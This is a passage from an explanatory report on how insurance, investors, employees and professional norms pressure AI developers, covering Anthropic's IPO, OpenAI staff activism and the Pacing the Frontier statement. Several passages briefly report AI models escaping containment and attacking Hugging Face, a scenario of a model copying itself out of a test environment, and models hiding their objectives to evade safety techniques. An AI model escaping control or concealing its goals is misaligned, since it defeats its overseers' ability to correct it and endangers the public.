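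There is some evidence that compulsory insurance works. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small firms did much less environmental damage after Texas made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee. Most production came from large firms, which the rule hardly affected. If AI followed the same pattern, compulsory insurance would change the conduct of small developers most, although the large ones train the most capable models. Trout responds that insurers would also correct the other problems, such as overconfidence and neglected research, but this is a prediction from theory.

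Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from such a policy, though it did not fund the paper. He acknowledges that insurers price known dangers fairly well but struggle with those nobody has imagined. Insurance also cannot cover human extinction or harm that a company causes deliberately.

### What insurers have done about AI

In 2025 insurers began to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for harm from generative AI. Until then, most policies had not mentioned AI, so insurers risked having to pay claims they had not priced in. Meanwhile start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re, began to sell cover specifically for AI.

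This new insurance covers small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. Older policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. So hardly anyone is insured against the catastrophes where Trout thinks insurers could do the most good.

One of his examples was a model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 resembled this, though it did far less damage. Insurers now have at least one real case to study, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such incidents will happen.

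In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout's figures make this plausible. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes and all the other risks they cover.

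Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders when shareholders or others sue them. According to research that Trout cites, these insurers often do little to stop misconduct by the companies they cover, so a higher premium may just be another expense, although in principle it is a direct way to make executives feel a risk.

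### Anthropic's flotation as a test of investor pressure

Investors can press a company by paying less for its shares, voting against its managers, or suing if it misleads them. Anthropic's flotation in autumn 2026 is a good test of all three, because the company markets itself on safety and described its dangers at unusual length.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. If investors pay 10% less for each share, the company has to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

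Investors as a whole paid $83 a share in Anthropic's IPO, a price that was above the company's forecast range and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares rose on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That same week, critics including Nobel and Turing prize winners publicly called the company unsafe.

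The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Some buyers may have regarded a reputation for safety as an asset. Share prices are also a poor measure of the worst risks. Investors who fear that Anthropic will cause a costly accident can sell its shares and buy Microsoft's, but they gain nothing by selling if they fear it will cause human extinction.

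### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Public shareholders cannot use their votes to force Anthropic to change course. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describe five kinds of shares.

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and others including the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
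| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, because their shares are then voted in the same proportions as the public's. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep control after doing so. They lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

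This structure protects the company both from shareholders who want it to move faster and from those who want it to be more careful. In a race, more shareholders probably want it to move faster. How careful Anthropic is therefore depends heavily on the founders and on the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

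OpenAI's history suggests that formal control may not be enough. In 2023 its board, which was bound by a nonprofit mission, dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and the directors most concerned with safety left. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the directors had put investors at risk and achieved "the exact opposite of their mission". This is only one case, and Fried is judging with hindsight, but the directors clearly overestimated what their legal powers would let them do.

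Delaware law gives shareholders of a public benefit corporation an unusual right to sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. A well-funded campaign group could afford the $2 million stake, but it would probably lose the suit because judges have to accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. People harmed by the company's models cannot sue under this law unless they also own enough shares.

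### What Anthropic had to disclose

Securities law applies to Anthropic regardless of how its voting power is divided. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or is misleading because of what it omits, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk as part of its brand, but that it is legally answerable for what it tells investors.

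According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Campaigners and legislators can now quote these admissions without relying on a leak.

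But the law rewards a company for warning people, whether or not it does anything about the danger. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, shareholders would find it hard to argue that it had hidden the risk. This gives a company reason to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the risk factors barely cover risks to everyone else. A successful securities lawsuit would also compensate investors who lost money, not the people the accident hurt.

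Anthropic presents its own caution as a business risk in its IPO filing. Its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company says its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, whoever wins in court. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Extra safety testing could also weaken its competitive position, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

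Investors were also thinking about public hostility to AI. Before the filing became public, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported, citing CNBC, that the filing would discuss how fearful and upset people are about what AI companies are doing. A company's lawyers list public opinion as a risk only if they think it could affect profits. The company could respond by testing more, but it could instead spend more on advertising.

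Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. This is the same collective action problem, now described to prospective investors.

### What fossil-fuel divestment achieved

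Shareholders who cannot outvote a company's founders can still sell their shares. Since about 2011, campaigners have asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) concluded in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* that even if university endowments and public pension funds sold everything they could, share prices would be unlikely to fall far for long, because investors with no objection would buy the shares.

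Later calculations support them. If the holders of 5% of a company's shares sell, a slightly lower price is enough to persuade the other investors to increase their holdings by the necessary 5% or so. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated that actual divestment had changed companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Socially minded investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change it by a full percentage point.

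Making capital more expensive might even backfire. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2022) found that heavily polluting firms tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose, perhaps because firms under pressure favour quick returns. An AI developer short of money might likewise cut tests that bring in no revenue. Higher financing costs would have little effect on Google and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their AI work from the profits of their other businesses.

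Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to matter more. A stigmatised company may struggle to recruit, win contracts or gain support in government. Restrictive laws also followed almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and apartheid South Africa. Divestment may not have caused these laws, because the same public anger could have produced both.

In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) analysed tens of thousands of news articles. They found that as the fossil fuel divestment campaign entered the American debate, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gained attention and legitimacy, although divestment itself made limited headway. By calling for something more radical, the campaigners may have made a tax look moderate. A campaign to sell AI shares might likewise make compulsory testing or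 insurance look moderate, but that may not be enough to get them enacted, since Congress has still not passed a carbon tax.

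## Employees as a source of pressure

A developer's leading researchers are harder to replace than its investors, because few people know how to train the most capable models and every developer wants to hire them. Investors who dislike a developer's conduct can only sell their shares to people who mind it less. Competition between developers weakens most outside pressure, but it gives these researchers more leverage, since one who leaves can take valuable skills to a rival.

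### When a developer gives way

Suppose executives want to do something that 40 leading researchers oppose. If going ahead raises each researcher's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points, and each departure costs $20 million in recruitment and delayed work, the expected cost is $80 million. Arguments about the decision might also distract other staff, costing another $20 million. A developer that cares only about profit will drop the plan if it is worth less than $100 million. It will go ahead if the plan is worth $2 billion, as releasing a leading model early might be.

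The $20 million figure is invented, but it may be too low for the best researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

A researcher's threat to leave works best if they have somewhere better to go. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's politics can do similar work at Anthropic for similar pay. Someone who thinks every developer is moving too fast would not slow the race by joining a competitor. Staff are therefore likely to have more influence over issues on which developers differ than over the speed of the race.

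Employees can also use their influence against caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Fortune (2023) reported that they threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### How outsiders reach employees

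Outside groups can change how many employees object to a decision and how easily those employees can act. In the example above, if a campaign persuaded another 20 leading researchers to object, the expected cost of departures would rise from $80 million to $120 million.

An argument that persuades outside researchers can soon reach people who train models, because many people in the two groups know each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls AI safety "a very small world". He means this as a criticism, since friends may be reluctant to judge each other's companies harshly.

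Governments can make it safer for employees to speak up. In a 2024 letter, covered in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. By then, OpenAI had dropped the contract terms that kept former staff from criticising it. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it gives them no general right to take confidential documents to a journalist.

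That limit matters because employees often have to reveal internal information to make a convincing complaint. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi sees the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent, while OpenAI said the employees had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

Outsiders can also create jobs for people who object. A well-funded government institute or nonprofit gives a worried researcher an alternative to working for another developer, although few of these organizations could match a developer's pay.

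### Google and Project Maven

Google employees won an early victory in 2018 when they protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

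The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and losing even a few leading researchers could have cost Google that much, although some managers expected the contract to lead to much more. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed six years of such campaigns and concluded that their success depended on a shared culture and on high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. He considered the prospects for further activism uncertain because either condition could change. His review may overstate employees' power, because complaints that managers quietly ignored are less likely to become public.

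The employees' victory over Maven did not last. Other contractors did the work, and Google dropped its pledge about weapons in 2025. By May 2026 it was among the companies supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Google also became more willing to resist its staff. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests, including office sit-ins, over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It may have responded more harshly because sit-ins are more disruptive than a letter, and because the contract, which it shared with Amazon, was worth $1.2 billion.

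### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

OpenAI's staff challenged the company over political donations in 2026. Leading the Future, an industry-funded network that opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation, had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million. They paid $25 million in 2025. In February 2026 the group said the rest would come by the end of March, but according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), it never arrived.

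Brockman described the donation as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability. Within weeks the company withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one.

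On 1 June 2026, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which said the company had never donated to a super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future, and did not let any outside political group speak for it. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

The separation was less complete than the statement implied. Transformer reports that Lehane had advised on setting up the network. In May, Nathan Leamer, the head of an affiliated group, had listed OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given money.

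About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. Brockman's message became public only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it.

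OpenAI's top-donating employees also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and to groups backing him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*). They gave much less than Brockman's $25 million, but their donations made the disagreement inside OpenAI public.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with making Brockman back down. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman's own explanation, that the issue had become a distraction, is partly consistent with both accounts, because distraction is one way unhappy employees cost a company money.

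The order of events suggests that staff pressure was only part of the cause. The second payment was already overdue before the May meeting. The employees' July pledge came after Brockman's message, so the pledge could at most have discouraged him from changing his mind. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, emphasises outside hostility, which had made any link to the group embarrassing.

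The concession was also easy to make, because Brockman kept $25 million, OpenAI gave up no product, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman already had doubts, and staff probably helped to settle the question.

Their influence on OpenAI's policy may matter more. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it has since backed an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its positions depend mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies say that executives have also responded to the political backlash against AI. These explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

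The company's changes of position have also hurt it in Washington. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, though a White House official called it an incredible partner. A developer whose staff can overturn its promises may find it harder to make agreements with the government, including agreements about safety.

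### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

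The statement came soon after OpenAI's models escaped that month. GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn's staff numbers to estimate the share of employees who had signed.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
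|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The Google percentage is probably too high, because it seems to compare signatories from across Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Unlike the Maven letter, this one had support from senior leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Signing was therefore easier than opposing an employer, especially at Anthropic, which may help explain why its share was so much higher.

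OpenAI also signed an open letter organised by Microsoft that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison describes the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting these models. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a government cannot easily control how fast people improve a model once they have their own copies.

In their comments, the signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, worried that a pause might concentrate power. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, complained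 that the wording understated the danger.

A vague request can still be useful if rivals learn from it what the others believe. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Seeing a rival's chief scientist sign the same statement could build some of the trust that mutual care requires in the two-developer game, although signing is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

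The change the signatories fear could weaken their influence. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote that the company's models do more of the work every month. If models eventually replace most researchers, executives will have less reason to fear researchers quitting. Staff may therefore have the least influence when AI research is advancing fastest.

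### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he said that neither company was "acting responsibly". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while his colleagues at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to win the race themselves.

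Other researchers had left with similar warnings. Fortune (2024) reported the departures from OpenAI of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling superhuman AI; and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A safety researcher left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, but the departure drew little attention.

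*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post received 159 million views. The post's message was not new, but it came after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and as Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). A company will find it harder to dismiss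 the person in charge of its alignment research than a departing employee, whom it can call disgruntled.

Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Coxon may have influenced its timing, but he did not introduce the idea to the industry's leaders. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

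### Why developers asked the government to act

Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries accept common rules, and that the United States and China coordinate. Karpf believes Amodei's fears are sincere but argues that the whole plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race and not worried enough to delay going public. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Trent writes that slowing frontier development "functions like a moat" around the companies already at the frontier. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses developers of wanting exemptions from antitrust law so they can form a cartel.

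An agreement to slow down could be profitable for developers. If five developers each spent $5 billion less on training new models, they would save $25 billion in total, whether or not they used the extra time to improve safety. The public would need some way to check that they had used it for that purpose. But self-interest does not explain all the support for the July statement. Some signatories worked at Meta and Thinking Machines, which would gain little from rules that protected OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead.

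Another complaint is that developers want the government to stop them from doing something they could stop on their own. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pairs the vice president's remark with the observation that nobody seems willing to slow down. Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), gives the usual defence that no company can risk slowing down alone. One signatory from OpenAI pointed out that companies might also break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

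This defence is stronger as a reason not to halt unilaterally than as a reason not to take smaller steps. Schulman wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the July incidents. But on 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

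By the end of September, Yildirim reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety and were planning a joint standards body, and OpenAI was backing two bills to require independent audits. But by early December Congress had not acted on the signatories' main concern. The SAFE AI Act, with its possible limits on speed, was still a discussion draft, and a September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to temporarily pause advanced AI development had not become law.

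### Who remains when worried employees leave

An employee who resigns gives up influence inside the company and may leave it with a less worried staff. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers fear a catastrophe. If 40% of them leave, along with 10% of the others, the worried share falls from 30% to 22%. If the company then fills the 190 vacancies and one in ten recruits is worried, the share falls to 20%. Fewer people will object to the next risky decision, and executives will have less to fear from ignoring them.

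Economists have found this kind of sorting in other occupations. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020) combined surveys, labour-market records and a laboratory experiment. Jobs that people considered immoral paid more, and the experiment indicated that the immorality itself helped raise wages. People who least minded acting immorally were the most likely to take such work.

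If AI work follows the same pattern, public disapproval will have two opposing effects. If it forced a developer with 5,000 employees and average pay of $500,000 to raise wages by 10%, the developer would pay another $250 million a year, which would give it a reason to improve its reputation. But the higher wages would also attract the people whom the disapproval bothered least. AI researchers' high pay is not itself evidence that disapproval raises wages, since their skills are scarce.

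Sorting in AI is more complicated because many people join a developer out of fear of the technology. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that a sense of doom attracts talent to the company and only sometimes drives people away. Marks says that more senior employees are more concerned. This is one insider's impression, but it suggests that worried people have not all left or lost influence. It also shows that worry alone does not stop people from building more powerful models.

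Worried researchers may instead gather at one developer. Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic. Such moves can make the more careful company better at safety research while leaving its rivals with fewer internal critics. In the two-developer game, this would strengthen employee pressure on A and weaken it on B, which would do little to assure either company that the other will be careful.

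Employees who stay at an AI developer often argue that someone less careful would replace them. This is a good reason to stay if they can change what the company does and their replacement would not try. But employees at every developer can make the same argument, and high pay gives many of them an incentive to believe it. If they all stay whatever their company does, executives have no reason to worry about losing them.

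Employees could put pressure on executives without first giving up their jobs. For example, 200 researchers could publicly promise to resign if their company skips a particular safety test. The promise would be more credible if other employers had offered to hire them. Coxon's appeal to his former colleagues is compatible with such a promise, because he urged them to "call for different conditions" and did not explicitly ask them to quit.

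## Norms and beliefs among the people who build AI

Nobody threatens to resign over most of the decisions that affect an AI model's safety. For example, a tester might notice late on a Friday that a model has given one strange answer out of thousands. No rule requires her to investigate, and nobody will know if she goes home. She will probably stay and look if she believes that dangerous behaviour first appears as rare oddities, and leave if she thinks such answers are noise.

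She faces no penalty, but her belief changes what she expects to find and how she would feel about having ignored it. In the two-developer game, executives who would be ashamed of carelessness face something like the penalty r. Because shame works even when no outsider could detect what they had done, it is valuable where outsiders know little.

Commercial goals influence which risks people feel responsible for. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines people who build AI products that act on a user's behalf. They were motivated to address risks to the product's success, such as poor performance, but were less motivated to address a risk when doing so competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) proposes that rewards increase AI developers' intrinsic motivation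 and sanctions reduce it, but this theory still needs testing.

### Baum's techniques

Baum lists several ways to make researchers want to build AI safely, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes some of them in more detail.

One way to change AI developers' incentives is to build social norms, through groups and conferences that openly promote safe AI. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their research, and the next year it moved to a checklist. Norms among researchers can be quite specific. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences, 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

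Researchers are also more likely to listen to people they respect. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. A campaigner making the same argument would have had less influence on engineers. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, dismissed fears of extinction, so researchers could choose whichever expert supported what they were already doing.

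Baum advises against describing AI as a race that somebody can win, and suggests emphasising that a rushed race would probably produce a very unsafe AI. He also recommends reassuring researchers that safety does not threaten their jobs, and treating them as good people who sometimes do bad things. An engineer who is called a villain is likely to defend his work instead of reconsidering it.

Baum also suggested enlisting allies whose money or approval researchers want, such as the military and car manufacturers, which need AI that won't crash their cars. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful customer may want fewer restrictions.

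When people who have publicly said they care about safety are reminded that they are acting otherwise, they feel an uncomfortable conflict that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They may resolve it by becoming more careful. For example, a colleague could ask someone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* why they had since joined a project to train a much stronger model. However, a vague commitment is easy to reconcile with almost any conduct, and the signatory could truthfully reply that the statement asked only for the means to slow down.

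Stigma makes some kinds of work embarrassing. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. Within days KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop lethal autonomous weapons, and the researchers ended the boycott. Their demand was clear and easy to meet, and KAIST depended on other academics' cooperation.

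### When a norm of restraint spreads

A norm is more likely to break down when people must give up more to follow it. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models when researchers will keep to a voluntary norm. Earlier findings gave reason to be sceptical of existing efforts. Other researchers had counted 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, but one study had found that ethical codes had virtually no effect on technology professionals.

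LaCroix and Mohseni divide 100 researchers at random into groups, which might represent laboratories. Each researcher has 1 unit and can either give up c of it to follow the norm or ignore the norm and keep it all. Unless enough members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their unit with probability r. Researchers compare their results with others' and tend to copy those who do better.

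People who ignore the norm do better than followers in the same group, because they share the benefit without paying the cost. Following it pays only if it might tip the group from failure to success:

r × m × chance of tipping the group > c

Suppose r × m is 0.5, c is 0.15, and half of each group has to follow the norm. In a group of four, a researcher tips the group if exactly one of the other three is a follower. When a third of the population follows the norm, the chance of this is 44%, so following it is worth 0.22, more than it costs. The norm then spreads until about 59% follow it, when another follower is too unlikely to make a difference. If fewer than 13% follow it at the start, it dies out. In groups of 20, the chance of tipping the group never exceeds 18%, so the norm collapses wherever it starts. (These figures leave out the random changes of strategy in the full simulations.)

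In the model, the norm's survival depends on how much danger researchers perceive. If researchers in groups of four came to expect a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.5, following the norm would never be worth more than 0.13, and the norm would collapse in those groups too.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, voluntary groups and modest requests, one policy at a time. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. But exaggerating is risky because researchers who notice it may ignore the next warning.

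Small groups help less when one careless developer can harm everyone. If there are five leading developers and all must be careful to avoid a disaster, the same costs make care worthwhile only if each has at least a 74% chance of being careful. The norm can spread to everyone above that level but collapses below it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists were in an unusually good position to restrain themselves in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

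The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the danger. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines the following year.

Scientists gave up little by complying, because the pause lasted only seven months and did not affect most of biology. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint included inventors of the technique. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own. Scientists also risked catching whatever they created, and many feared that doing nothing would lead legislators to impose stricter rules.

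Commercial competition soon tested the norm. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the insulin gene. They used a plasmid, a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training faced that kind of competition. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A request closer to Berg's would name one experiment to postpone, such as letting a model train its successor without human review. Developers would give up less by agreeing, and their researchers could more easily tell if the company broke the agreement.

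### How unsafe practice becomes normal

Norms can also weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. When people depart from a safe practice and no disaster follows, they gradually come to see the departure as normal.

Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers argued that cold weather could make the seals fail. The launch had already been delayed several times, and managers overruled them. NASA had originally required evidence that a flight was safe, but by then engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight,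 killing all seven astronauts.

The first two causes Barkett and colleagues identify are production pressure and false assurance from prior success. The third is structural secrecy, where an organisation's divisions keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators had become used to handling small faults without systematic reports. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the aviation regulator.

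A run of AI releases without a disaster can give false assurance even when the risk is serious. If every release carried a 2% risk of disaster, ten in a row would still pass without one 82% of the time. That record would be even weaker evidence about the safety of an eleventh model that was much more capable. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, such assurance would lower r and could make a norm of caution collapse.

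Some evidence suggests that AI companies are drifting in this way. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned over the priority given to products, and to safety policies that companies write, apply and enforce themselves. They also cite OpenAI's account of how its models escaped containment in July 2026. The escape shows that the safeguards failed, but not that people had gradually learned to ignore warnings.

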